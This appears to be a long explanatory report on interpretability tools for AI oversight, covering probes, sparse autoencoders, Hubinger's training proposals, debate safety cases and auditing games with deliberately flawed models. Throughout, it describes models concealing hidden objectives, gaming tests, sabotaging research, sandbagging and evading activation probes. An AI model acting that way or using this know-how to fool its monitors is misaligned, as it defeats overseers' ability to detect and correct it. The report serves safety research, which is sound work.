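# Interpretability tools for AI overseers and for the AI systems they oversee

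## The tools, the two roles and the argument for giving tools to one side

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that studies the computation inside an AI model, beyond its outputs and behavior. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as Claude and Gemini, converts text into numbers, transforms the numbers over many stages and converts the result back into text. The details of those stages come from training rather than from a programmer, so a developer can look up every number in the model and still not know what any of them stands for. An interpretability tool, called a transparency tool in older texts, is any method that reads or explains this internal computation.

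Much of the interest in these tools comes from oversight, which *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) defines as the ability to detect undesired behaviours or properties. The report, written for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI, draws on interviews with 25 experts. Its definition covers audits before a model's release, monitoring during training and use, and investigations after something has gone wrong. The most informative signal at present is the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer, but Taylor and colleagues think it is likely to degrade. They call methods that read a model's internals a promising backstop that is not yet mature enough to make up for that loss.

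AI systems, as well as human overseers, can use interpretability tools. They can also learn about the tools from published papers, and developers can train them on the tools' output. This raises the question of whether the overseer, the overseen system, or both should have the tools. One-sided access means that the overseer has them and the overseen system does not.

### Two roles and two kinds of access

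An overseer is a person or model that judges whether another AI system, called the overseen system, behaves acceptably. If a bank has one language model draft replies to complaints and a second model check each draft for false promises, the drafting model is the overseen system and the checking model is the overseer. Evaluators and auditors are overseers who test a system at a particular time, such as before its release.

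Overseer and overseen system are roles in a task, and one model can fill both. In *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation FAR.AI, a model called Kimi K3 rated two other models' actions and its own for suspicious behaviour. Withholding tools from the overseen system is harder to arrange when copies of one model do both jobs.

Overseers also differ in how much access they have to a model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box access, which only lets an auditor send queries and observe outputs, from white-box access, which also lets the auditor inspect the model's inner workings. These include the weights, which are numbers fixed by training, and the activations, which change with every input. An auditor with black-box access to the bank's model can send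 it ten thousand invented complaints and read the replies. With white-box access, the auditor can also record what the network computes while it writes each reply, or retrain a copy and see what new behaviour appears.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box testing as the minimum for any audit, because repeated queries give concrete evidence of how a particular system behaves in practice. Business customers of closed models are generally limited to such testing. *Rogue AI agents* points out that they can examine outputs, tool calls and logs, but have to trust the provider about the activations.

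### What the tools read and what they return

Activations are the numbers a neural network computes internally while it processes an input. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector for each token, which is a list of usually several thousand numbers, according to *J-Space*, an explainer on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A forty-layer model therefore produces four hundred vectors for a ten-token sentence, none of which a person can interpret by reading the numbers.

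A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to detect one property, such as whether a statement is false. They run labelled true and false statements through the model and save the activation vector *x* at a chosen layer for each one. Then they fit weights *w* and a constant *b* so that the sum *w·x + b* is high for the false statements and low for the true ones. For a new statement, the probe computes the same sum and flags the statement if the sum is above a threshold the overseer has picked. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) compares the method to decoding what a person perceives from a brain scan. It describes a classifier that sorted unambiguous truths and lies with 94% accuracy using activations from the twelfth layer of Llama-3-8B, a small model.

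Running a probe adds very little computation because the model computes its activations anyway. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that Google DeepMind has put probes into user-facing versions of Gemini to catch people who want help with cyberattacks. They also found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. Similarly, an earlier probe for truthfulness failed on sentences containing the word "not". *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) interpreted this as a sign that some probes track something that happened to accompany truth in the training examples rather than truth itself.

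A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few dictionary entries. Nobody has to choose a property in advance, because someone labels each entry afterward by looking at the texts on which it is strong. An entry that is strong on passages about logins and weak elsewhere might be labeled "passwords", but the label is a guess that later texts may show to be wrong. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) combines the two methods by fitting probes to dictionary entries instead of raw activations. The probes predict whether an AI agent needs to call an outside program at its next step and how risky that step is. A person can then look up which entries drove the prediction.

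A verbalizer is a model that turns activations into text. The one in *Activation Oracles* (2025) takes an English question and vectors from a target model. Researchers insert the vectors at positions where words would normally go. In one test, the target had learned to conceal a secret word, and the verbalizer had to recover it from the target's activations. Natural language autoencoders, a newer design, use ordinary English where a sparse autoencoder would use its dictionary. However, they also make false claims about the target's input text, and *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that the rate of false claims does not fall with training.

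A reading is a tool's output for one input or one model, such as a probe's score, a list of dictionary entries or a verbalizer's paragraph.

### How an overseen system can gain from the tools

The most direct route is for the system to run the tools on itself. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes an AI agent that directs two helpers, one to extract sparse-autoencoder entries from a language model and one to explain them. The agent can complete the whole procedure without a person confirming each step. An agent with white-box access to its own weights could in principle run the same procedure on itself. A variant that takes less compute teaches the model to describe its own activation vectors. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026) does this with labelled findings from earlier interpretability work.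 It keeps the language model frozen and trains only a small adapter, which has one more parameter than the activation vector has dimensions.

A system can also benefit from interpretability tools without using them, because its training data include published research about them. *The case for removing alignment and ML research* argues that a model would need to know roughly how its overseers' methods work to have a good chance of defeating those methods. According to the essay, current training data contain much of that knowledge, and a model could almost certainly not work it out from scratch. The essay therefore proposes removing the research from the data.

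Training on readings is a third route, and it requires no knowledge on the system's part. A developer who adds a probe's score to the training objective is training against a reading, which means changing the model so that the tool's output improves. If the penalty falls on activations that point in the direction the probe marks as "falsehood", training can reduce it either by making the model state fewer falsehoods or by making it represent falsehood in some other direction. In the second case, the system's internals change to suit the tool, but its conduct stays the same.

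A system may also sense its own internal states without a tool. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025) warn in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* that models with this ability might disguise their internal processes from monitors that read activations. However, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence for such privileged access as mixed.

An overseer can close only some of these routes. Withholding tools and weights stops a system from running the tools on itself, filtering the training data limits what it learns from papers, and keeping readings out of training removes the pressure to produce favorable ones. Rules about who holds the tools don't affect what a system can sense without them.

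### Four premises for one-sided access

One-sided access is meant to protect the evaluator's edge, which is whatever the overseer can learn about the system that the system can neither predict nor control. The argument for one-sided access has four premises, which are this report's own reconstruction and not taken from any one advocate.

1. The tools show something that outputs do not.
2. The system cannot predict or control the reading.
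3. Nobody changes the system to suit the reading, on purpose or by accident.
4. The overseer can turn readings into correct decisions.

An overseer has reason to want interpretability tools if they reveal something new that the overseer can act on. There is a separate reason to keep the tools from the overseen system. If that system can anticipate or shape a tool's reading, the reading may give the overseer no information.

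An experiment by Hollinsworth and colleagues provides a test case. They asked a model each multiple-choice exam question ten times and kept only the questions on which it chose the same letter every time. They took that letter to be the model's belief. They then asked these questions again with a hint that an answer key gave a different letter, and collected the cases where the model switched to that letter without mentioning the key. They appended the question "Would you have given the same answer without the answer key?" and supplied the reply themselves, once as "Yes" and once as "No". A probe scored the model's activations each time, and they used the difference between the two scores as the reading. In Qwen3.5 models with at least nine billion parameters, their most elaborate probe separated the false answers from the honest ones almost perfectly.

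Consider first whether the probe adds anything. The written answer is just "D", which could be a belief, a mistake or deference to the key. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) cites evidence that a model can encode the correct answer internally while consistently generating a wrong one, so there is something to find. A second experiment in *Telling FIBS* makes the point more sharply. Two specially trained models both deny having the same hidden goal; for one the denial is true and for the other it is a lie. With the chain of thought removed, the transcripts have the same structure and no reader of the text could sort them. The probe did so with an AUROC of 99.5%. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores above a randomly chosen honest answer; guessing gives 50%.)

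However, the same study also tested a baseline that uses no activations. It compares the probability the model gives to an admission with the probability it gives to a denial. On eight models with hidden goals, this baseline reached a median of 91.3%, against 90.8% for the probe. Ordinary customers don't see these probabilities, but they are part of the model's output. If a simple question recovers most of what the probe recovers, the first premise is weaker, and restricting access to the probe protects little.

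Suppose the model that answered "D" can predict that a probe will read its final tokens, and can shift its activations there so that the probe doesn't flag the answer. The overseer is then worse off than with no probe, because the absence of a flag looks like evidence of honesty. Even without control over its activations, a system that could predict which answers the overseer would check could give false answers only where it expected no check. It is uncertain how far present models could do either, but probes have a poor record against opponents who can adapt. Kramár and colleagues say that their improvements do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adjust their prompts to get past the probe. Those attackers can change only the input, and a system able to run the probe on itself would presumably find a way past it more easily.

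The third premise fails in a different way, which doesn't require the system to foresee anything. If the developer sees the high readings on "D" answers and trains the model until they fall, the model may now answer B, or it may still answer D while the old probe no longer detects the falsehood. The reading is equally low in both cases, so telling them apart takes a second method that wasn't used in training. A developer who trains ten versions and releases the one with the cleanest readings applies a milder form of the same pressure. Developers can also apply it by accident. Hollinsworth and colleagues mention numerous incidents in which developers unintentionally put training pressure on the chain of thought, and nothing obvious prevents the same mistake with activations.

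Before acting on a probe's flag, an overseer needs to know how common lying is, because that affects how likely the flag is to be correct. In the hidden-goal experiment, the probe flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials. At those rates, if 100 of 10,000 denials were lies, the overseer would get 94 correct flags and 297 false ones, so fewer than a quarter of the flags would be correct. If half the denials were lies, about 97% of the same probe's flags would be correct.

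A tool can also mislead when it detects no deception. One of the trained models steered business customers towards a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, and denied it when asked, but behaved normally with users of the free service. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 2% of honest answers, the probe caught 94% of the model's denials to business customers but only 2% of the same denials to free users. The researchers suggest that the persona the model adopts for free users may in some sense "believe" that it has no hidden goal. An auditor who tested only the free service would have passed the model, even though the probe was working and nobody had deceived it. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* argues more generally that errors in the tools rule out very confident conclusions, even if models cannot hide their thoughts on purpose.

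### The case for sharing the tools

Some researchers would prefer to give the tools to more parties, including the system itself. A model whose activations encode B while it writes "D" has, in a sense, the means to correct itself, and showing it a reading of those activations might prompt it to do so. Asking models to recheck their answers has had mixed results. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* lists studies in which self-correction helped and one in which it could make performance worse. An internal signal might work better than a request alone. *Introspective Interpretability* proposes the larger aim of models that accurately explain their own mechanisms and behaviour. An overseer would still want to check those explanations independently, which requires at least one tool that the model does not control.

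The other argument is that AI systems could speed up safety research, but to do much of it they will have to know how the tools work. Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and improves programs, to search for new probe designs, and it found one that beat their other baselines. They conclude that some safety research can already be automated.

This does not mean that every system must know about the tools. *The case for removing AI alignment and ML from the training dataset* (2023) answers the objection by proposing that developers train the base model without alignment research, screen it with whatever tools exist, and only then specialise it as a research helper, under close monitoring. An overseer therefore uses the tools on the model before the model learns about them. But this is safe only if the screening works, and the separation between helpers and general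 models lasts only until a developer trains the next general model on what the helpers have published.

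## Hubinger's 2019–2020 training proposals, in which the overseer inspects the model

Screening a model before it learns how its overseers work can catch only the problems it has at that point. In 2019 and 2020 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at OpenAI and then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed ways to inspect a model throughout training, often with help from the model itself. The proposals are now dated. They cite GPT-2 as a successful current language model, and they assume tools far better than any that existed. They are still useful because they specify who would use the tools and what an overseer would have to know.

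### Informed oversight

The proposals build on a problem that Paul Christiano, who mentored Hubinger's 2019 work, called informed oversight: an overseer who rewards a system has to know what the system knows, or it will reward the wrong things. Arbital's *Informed oversight* gives a formal version. Agent A produces an action *y* and receives a reward *B(y)* from an overseer, B. The overseer wants A to maximize *U(y)*, the action's real value. This works if *B(y)* is an efficient estimate of *U(y)* relative to A, which means roughly that A cannot predict the overseer's errors. In symbols, for every action *y* open to A,

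E[*B(y)* | what A knows] = E[*U(y)* | what A knows].

When this holds, the action with the highest expected reward also has the highest expected value. If it fails for some action, A can receive more reward for that action than its value.

A teacher grading an essay may know far more history than the student and still not know that the student copied two pages from an obscure book. The student expects a high grade for worthless work, and getting one encourages more copying. Being more intelligent wouldn't solve this, because the teacher lacks a fact that the student has. If the student were a language model, a tool that found the copied source in its activations could give the overseer that fact without requiring the overseer to understand the rest of the network.

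### Relaxed adversarial training

Hubinger's 2019 post, *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, includes a calculation of how little good behaviour in training proves. Suppose a model acts acceptably with the same unknown probability *p* at every step, and the overseer initially considers all values of *p* equally likely. After *n* acceptable steps in training, the probability of at least one unacceptable act in the next *m* steps is

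*m* / (*m* + *n* + 1).

With a million training steps and a million deployment steps, that is about one half. To bring it down to 1%, training has to be about 99 times as long as deployment.

The calculation also assumes that the model can't distinguish training from deployment, but a deceptive model would look for differences. The post borrows an example from Christiano in which a model misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody had factored. The model could check the factors by multiplying them, but no tester could produce the input.

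In ordinary adversarial training, an adversary searches for inputs on which the model behaves badly, and the developer penalizes the model for them. The relaxed version lets the adversary describe a situation without constructing it, for example "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". The overseer then estimates what the model would do there. The penalty is

P(a deployment input fits the description) × P(the model acts unacceptably, given that it fits).

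If one input in a thousand fits the description and the overseer thinks the model would misbehave on half of those, the penalty is 0.0005. Training pushes the penalty down while improving the model's performance on its task.

The overseer in this scheme is Amp(M), an "amplified" version of the model M. In the simplest case, it is a human who answers questions with M's help. Amp(M) also plays the adversary, so M contributes to every part of its own evaluation. This helps with informed oversight, because the human can ask M about anything M knows, provided M answers honestly. But the overseer needs a good picture of deployment to estimate the first probability, and *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* acknowledges that M may need to learn more about deployment too, which would help a deceptive M choose when to misbehave. Another hard case in the post is a model that has learned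 the overseer's own standard and misbehaves only where it expects the overseer not to object.

To guard against this, Amp(M) starts out uncertain and clears a model only if the model is transparent enough that a problem would have been visible, so a model gains nothing by being opaque. However, this rule is useful only if some capable model can pass, and Hubinger considers the existence of such a model the most critical condition. He also concludes that Amp(M) would have to know more about M than M knows about itself. This is close to the evaluator's edge described in the previous section, but here the overseer has to gain it while relying on M's help.

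### Who holds the tools in each design

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) compares eleven designs. All use transparency tools in some way, and five include relaxed adversarial training. The table shows six designs that differ in who inspects the model.

| Design | Who uses the tools | What they inspect | What happens to the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with transparency tools | Humans alone | The agent after training | Humans discard a bad agent and start again |
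| Imitative amplification with intermittent oversight | A human helped by an earlier version of the model | The model, at intervals | Humans fix the problem or change approach |
| Imitative amplification with relaxed adversarial training | A human helped by the model | The model, throughout training | They become part of the training signal |
| Narrow reward modelling with transparency tools | Humans alone | The reward model and the agent | They can become part of the training signal |
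| Debate with transparency tools | The debaters | Each other | A debater uses them to win |
| Amplification alongside reinforcement learning | A human helped by a separate model, M | The agent, and M itself | They become part of both training signals |

Hubinger doubts that humans working alone after training would catch a deceptive model, since it might be very hard to build tools that withstand a model trying to trick them. Imitative amplification gives the humans a more capable assistant. The developer trains a model, M, to imitate the answers of a human who has M's help, then repeats the process with the improved M. In practice, M could also stand in for the human some of the time, which would make the overseer even more like the system it oversees.

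Training M on the overseer's findings could steer it away from deception before it starts, but because this training penalizes what the overseer detects, M might learn only to pass inspection. Hubinger warns that this could become more likely if the developer trains M to win approval instead of to imitate, because M then has a direct incentive to fool the human. Training for approval could also make it less likely, because M might give the human more helpful information and so make the overseer better at its job.

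The last design in the table separates the overseer from the overseen system the most. An agent, π, learns to act in an environment. A different model, M, learns to give a human the information needed to predict π's actions, and the human uses M and the tools to estimate whether π will do something catastrophic. After training, the developer discards π and deploys only M.

Access is one-sided for π, since M helps the human use the tools and π has no part in the inspection. But M learns from π's behaviour, so π could still choose its actions to influence M's training. It could also escape its sandbox before anyone discards it. Separating π from M protects the developer from the temporary agent, but M still has to take part in its own inspection, because M is the model that people end up using and its overseer is Amp(M).

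### Oversight by an earlier checkpoint

If M has become deceptive, a human who relies on M's help to inspect M may get no warning. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* calls this the recursion problem and suggests using an older copy of the model that the developer already trusts. (A saved copy of a model from partway through training is a checkpoint.)

Let *N* be the smallest number of training steps after which the new model could convince a human, working with the trusted checkpoint and the tools, that it is acceptable when it is not. The developer has to inspect the model before *N* steps have passed. If the inspection finds a problem, the overseer searches the intermediate checkpoints for the first one with the problem, and the developer retrains from the one before it. If the problem persists once it appears, a binary search through a thousand checkpoints takes about ten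 inspections. If the inspection finds nothing, the new model can become the trusted checkpoint for the next round.

The new model may turn bad well before *N* steps have passed, but the method still works if the older model, using the tools, can understand its successor before the successor can deceive it. Hubinger notes that the overseer is always at least as strong as the version the new model learned to imitate. However, the new model can become stronger than that version, for example by finding a more compact way to do the same work. Even a stronger overseer could miss the change if the tools make hiding it easier than finding it.

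Neither document gives a way to measure *N*, and a developer who overestimates it gets no warning, because a model that successfully deceives the overseer looks the same as an honest one. The older checkpoint may also be untrustworthy. The 2019 post describes models that are honest only because they haven't yet had the time or information to realize that deception would serve them. If the new model has realized this, an older copy that reads its reasoning might reach the same conclusion and help hide the deception. The overseer would therefore have to check what the model would do after learning more, as well as what it does now.

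### Debate with transparency tools

In the debate proposal, a developer trains a model to win arguments against a copy of itself in front of a human judge. Each debater can cross-examine the other as it was earlier in the debate, and the judge sees the answers. Hubinger also gives the debaters transparency tools. Each debater can inspect the other's internals as they were two moves ago and win by showing the judge evidence of deceptive or otherwise dangerous thinking.

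In this design, the judge has no interpretability tools and sees only the evidence the debaters present. The proposal does not rule out giving the judge tools as well, which would let the judge check whether Alice has reported a reading correctly. Without them, the judge depends on Bob to expose a false report, and Bob has an incentive to dispute true reports too.

Each debater inspects the other, so access is two-sided. The "earlier" Bob is from earlier in the same conversation, not from an earlier stage of training, so Alice isn't examining a weaker model. Her one advantage is that he can't change his past computation in response to her questions. Because Alice and Bob share a model, as it learns to find suspicious patterns in Bob, it also learns which patterns get caught. Training might then produce debaters that think honestly, or debaters whose dishonest thinking the tools don't show.

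The design relies on rivalry to prevent the second outcome, since a debater wins by reporting a hidden flaw it finds in its opponent. But Alice and Bob are copies, and if both have the same hidden aim, Alice would win one debate by exposing Bob's but give the developer a reason to train the aim out of both of them. A model that cared more about the aim than about winning would not report it.

Hubinger raises two other difficulties. The second debater has to defend whichever position the first didn't choose, so it makes arguments it doesn't believe, and a rule against deception has to allow for this. The debaters also need practice at catching deception, which seems to require creating the deceptive models that the developer is trying to avoid.

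### The objection that a deceptive model will fool the tools

An objection from the same period holds that oversight can be no better than the interpretability tool it relies on. The overseer judges the model from the tool's description, which has to leave things out to be readable. Suppose a network that recognizes cars contains a branch for dim light, and the tool omits it as a routine adjustment. But the network will be deployed at night, and it uses darkness as its signal to start misbehaving. Even an overseer as intelligent as the model would never see the branch. If the tool could identify the branch as important, it could report that the model was deceptive, and the overseer would have nothing to do. On this view, it would be better to train a deception detector directly, without a separate tool.

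The argument is strongest against an overseer who gets one fixed summary. An overseer who can ask what the summary left out is in a better position, and the verbalizers described in the previous section accept questions. A directly trained detector would need examples of deceptive models, just as the debaters would. Still, the weakness is real, because a model that has learned which details a tool drops can hide things in them.

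Hubinger concedes in reply that there is little hope of catching a fully deceptive model that is trying to fool the tools, and says their purpose is to guide training so that it never produces such a model. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* likewise says that oversight has to work only for models that training could reach. Hubinger's preferred method is to check for myopia, meaning that the model chooses its output by a fixed standard, such as how closely the output matches what a human would say, and ignores the output's later consequences. A model has to care about consequences before it has a reason to deceive. If myopia is easier to verify than honesty, an overseer could detect when a model stops being myopic and intervene before it becomes deceptive.

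Inspecting a model throughout training is a better plan than examining it once it is finished, but it assumes that deception develops slowly compared with the interval between inspections. That is plausible if deception requires several abilities that training builds up one at a time, but less so if the model already has those abilities and needs only one more fact, such as how to tell a test from real use. Hubinger gives arguments for expecting enough warning, but no measurements.

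It also assumes that someone can define myopia precisely enough for a tool to detect it. Hubinger hopes so, but warns that reinforcement learning on multi-step goals could push a model away from myopia. Developers now use that kind of training to build agents for long tasks, so the overseer might have to find some other early sign.

The reply is weakest when the overseer's findings enter training. Hubinger argued that the developer then faces only ordinary overfitting, because the model isn't yet trying to deceive anyone. But overfitting is enough to violate the previous section's third premise, that nobody changes the system to suit the reading. If training removes the signs of non-myopia but not the non-myopia itself, the overseer loses its early warning even though the model hasn't deceived anyone. Inspecting the model intermittently avoids some of this training pressure, but retraining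 until an inspection succeeds brings part of it back.

Finally, the procedure needs a trustworthy first checkpoint. A model early in training may be too weak to deceive anyone, but if the developer starts inspecting only after the model has been trained on most of the internet, it may already have learned how the tools work.

### The 2025 safety case for debate

Later work on debate uses interpretability for a different purpose. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a developer might argue that a slightly superhuman research agent is safe to use inside an AI company. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The main danger in this setting is that the agent sabotages research, for example by producing false results.

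The sketch uses a form of debate in which one copy of the model breaks an answer into smaller claims and another copy estimates how likely each claim is to be true. The debaters argue about claims, and the training reward comes from simulated human judgements. The safety case then has to establish four things:

- the model has learned to play the debate game well;
- playing well means giving correct answers in all but a small fraction of cases;
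- continued training during deployment keeps the error rate below a limit, ε;
- errors at that rate can't add up to an unacceptable outcome.

The last claim restricts where the developer can use the agent. If the agent takes 10,000 actions and ε is 0.1%, the developer has to plan for ten bad actions. Buhl and colleagues assume that each would be as harmful as possible, so the setting is safe only if ten such actions could not cause a disaster. They therefore place the agent in an offline data centre that developers reset after each run.

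Interpretability is relevant to the first claim. A model could avoid trying certain winning arguments so that training never reinforces them. This is called exploration hacking, and the silent debaters described above would be an example. The developer needs an "exploration guarantee", which is evidence that the model isn't passing up large rewards. Buhl and colleagues strongly expect this to require new white-box techniques. One of their ideas is to analyse the structure of the weights for signs that some additional training data would have an unusually large effect on the model's reward. They also suggest methods that need no access to internals, such as freezing one debater and training the other against it to see whether the frozen debater's reward falls.

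The developer, rather than the debaters, would apply these checks. The developer would only have to determine whether the model could have earned much more reward than it did, which is a narrower question than Hubinger's because it doesn't require defining deception or finding it in the activations. But a high reward is evidence of honesty only if the judges reward correct answers, so the argument depends equally on good human input. Random mistakes by the judges should average out over training, but the model would learn to exploit a systematic bias.

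Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone could make a strong safety case of this kind yet. They are optimistic about exploration guarantees but do not know how to get robust ones, which they call a major gap in the argument.

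## Auditing games: what auditors find with and without access to a model's internals

In an auditing game, one group of researchers trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and a second group tries to find it without knowing what it is. Unlike Hubinger's proposals, these games use tools that exist now. Because the organizers know the flaw, they can compare auditors who see the model's internals with auditors who see only its outputs. This makes the games the most direct test of the first premise of the argument for one-sided access, that the tools show something outputs do not.

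### The hidden-objective game of 2025

Later games build on one that Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops Claude, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). The model's flaw was that it had learned to write answers that reward models grade highly, even when those grades are wrong, and to conceal that it was doing so. Developers train a reward model to predict how people would rate an answer, then use it to grade another model's answers during training. Where the reward model's predictions are wrong, the model in training can earn a high grade for something users dislike.

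*Open source replication of the auditing game model organism* describes a copy that Anthropic later released, based on the openly available model Llama 3.3 70B. (A "model organism" is a model that researchers have deliberately given a flaw to study it.) The copy went through the same three stages of training as the original. Anthropic first trained it on invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models, so that it learned about the biases before being trained to exploit them. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the kind of story in such documents, in which researchers at Oxford discover that reward models across the industry prefer behaviours users don't like, other laboratories confirm it, and the public shares AI-written recipes that contain chocolate where it doesn't belong. Later training taught the model to act on the biases without disclosing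 them. The finished copy pursued the objective in situations outside its training and did not reveal it under automated questioning.

Four teams of people investigated the original model, and three found the objective. This result doesn't show that interpretability made the difference, because the model had learned its objective partly from documents that describe it. An auditor with the training data could find the explanation by searching for text about reward models, without examining the model's activations.

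Auditors can also look for secrets in the model's outputs. A chat model's input contains markers that separate the user's turns from the model's own. In user persona sampling, a technique introduced by Marks and colleagues, the auditor uses these markers to have the model write the user's next message instead of a reply. A model that has learned to keep a secret when answering questions may still reveal it when writing as the user.

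People can play a game like this only once, since afterward they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes a rerun with AI agents that could chat with the model, search its training data by meaning and use interpretability tools. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on an early hypothesis, so the researchers ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. They call both the interpretability tools and the data search key to winning. If an agent needed both, the tools added something that the search alone did not, but they were useful only with the search.

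*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents equipped with natural language autoencoders could find the cause of a model's misbehaviour without its training data. This matters most to outside auditors, who may get access to a model's activations but not its training data, whereas a developer auditing its own model has both.

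### AuditBench

Testing a tool on one model with one flaw gives limited evidence of how well it works. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model praises the work of Anthropic researchers whatever its quality and treats everyone else normally. Another subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy. When a third is given an impossible programming problem, it writes code that returns the answers needed to pass the tests and presents it as a complete solution.

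The researchers trained four models for each behaviour, combining two ways of teaching the behaviour with two ways of training the model not to confess to it. They taught the behaviour through either 6,000 chat transcripts, half of which demonstrated it, or 40,000 invented documents reporting that the model behaves that way. After this step, Sheshadri and colleagues report in a post on the study, the transcript-trained models confessed on about 9% of test prompts when asked, and the document-trained models on 51%. The researchers therefore trained the models not to confess, using either examples of good concealment alone or Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which also penalized examples of confession. KTO produced models that were harder to audit.

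The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always have ordinary conversations with the model it was investigating, and in most set-ups it had one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to list ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model in each of 13 set-ups.

Several of the tools rely on the model's text. With prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of a reply and the model continues it. With text completion, the model continues a passage that has no chat format. Prefilling, text completion and user persona sampling each had two versions. The agent wrote each prompt itself in the plain version, while a helper model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts and returned all the results in the "scaffolded" version. The researchers also gave some agents reports from Petri, an automated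 tester that holds long conversations with a model and scores them for worrying behaviour.

Five set-ups used the model's activations. Two offered sparse-autoencoder entries and a verbalizer's descriptions. A third offered the logit lens, which converts activations partway through the network into the words the model would predict if it stopped there. The other two used steering, in which the auditor adds a vector to the activations while the model writes, to push the model towards honesty or confession.

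| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Uses activations | Success rate over all models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | 35.5% |
| Plain prefilling, persona sampling or text completion | No | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from Petri | No | 30.9% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | No | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded persona sampling | No | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | No | 58.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

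Whether white-box tools helped depended on how the model was trained. On document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On transcript-trained models with the same weaker training, the rate stayed at about 34%. On models trained with KTO, agents with white-box tools scored lower than agents with chat alone, by 3.5 percentage points for document-trained models and 3.8 for transcript-trained ones. On the hardest group, transcript-trained models with KTO, no tool of any kind raised the success rate by more than 2.1 points.

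White-box tools could still find things that conversation missed. One model is sceptical of AI regulation, but only when it discusses specific laws. On the easiest version of this model, an agent with only chat identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. The agent succeeded in 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder, whose entries about AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy, and in 14 with the verbalizer. However, it succeeded in 15 runs with scaffolded prefilling and 15 with scaffolded text completion, so an agent could get the same information from the model's outputs by prompting it in enough different ways. None of the white-box tools helped with the model that flatters Anthropic researchers. Scaffolded persona sampling did, because the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then tested how the model treated such users.

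This is evidence against a strong version of the first premise, but the comparison isn't quite even. The agent could give the scaffolded tools a hint, so if it suspected a bias about regulation, it could request a hundred prompts on that subject. It couldn't direct the sparse-autoencoder, verbalizer and logit-lens tools, which returned readings from the same 50 generic prompts every time. An auditor who could use them on a conversation in which the model was misbehaving might learn more from the activations.

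"Black-box" access also covers more than the ordinary chat that most customers get. The techniques that did best require control over how a reply starts or over the markers that show whose turn it is. A developer could give outside auditors that control without showing them any weights or activations. Based on AuditBench's figures, this would help them more than the interpretability tools would.

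### Accurate tools that don't help the agent

Before running full investigations, Sheshadri and colleagues tested each tool without an agent. They applied the tool to a model, gave all the tool's output to Claude Haiku 4.5 at once and asked for ten guesses at the planted behaviour. In a second test, a grader who already knew the behaviour judged whether individual outputs pointed to it. Tools that did well in tests like these often failed to improve the agent's success rate. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap.

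Some agents made little use of their tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never called it. On document-trained models whose behaviour the scaffolded version reliably brought out, agents with the plain version found that behaviour in only about 15% of runs. Agents with prefilling often made the model begin with words it would probably have written anyway. The tools worked in these cases, and scaffolding helped because the agent no longer had to decide when and how to use them.

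Other agents relied on their tool too much. Those with Petri's reports questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them asked about ideas from the reports, such as self-preservation, that had nothing to do with the planted behaviours. Compared with agents that had chat alone, they detected the model that defers to users who are wrong much more often (41 runs out of 64, against 17) and the model that withholds information to protect animals much less often (37, against 60). Steering towards honesty did more damage, because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the agents then investigated them.

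An agent can also have good evidence and draw the wrong conclusion. For the model that cheats on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder returned entries about the format of competitive programming problems. The agent then tested the model with generic puzzles and coding questions, but never with an impossible problem. Petri's reports on another model described its growing enthusiasm over a conversation. This was the planted behaviour, but agents took it for flattery. A grader who knows the answer recognizes such clues easily, but the agent has to think of the right hypothesis among very many.

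These failures concern the fourth premise, that the overseer can turn readings into correct decisions. They also occur in audits that don't use interpretability. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), no one used the models' activations. An auditing agent tested five models, three of which had learned to sabotage work at Anthropic. In its notes on individual conversations, the agent almost always flagged the sabotage correctly, but in its overall report it missed two of the three saboteurs because the incriminating cases got lost among thousands of conversations. A person who read the highest-scoring conversations classified all five models correctly within two hours.

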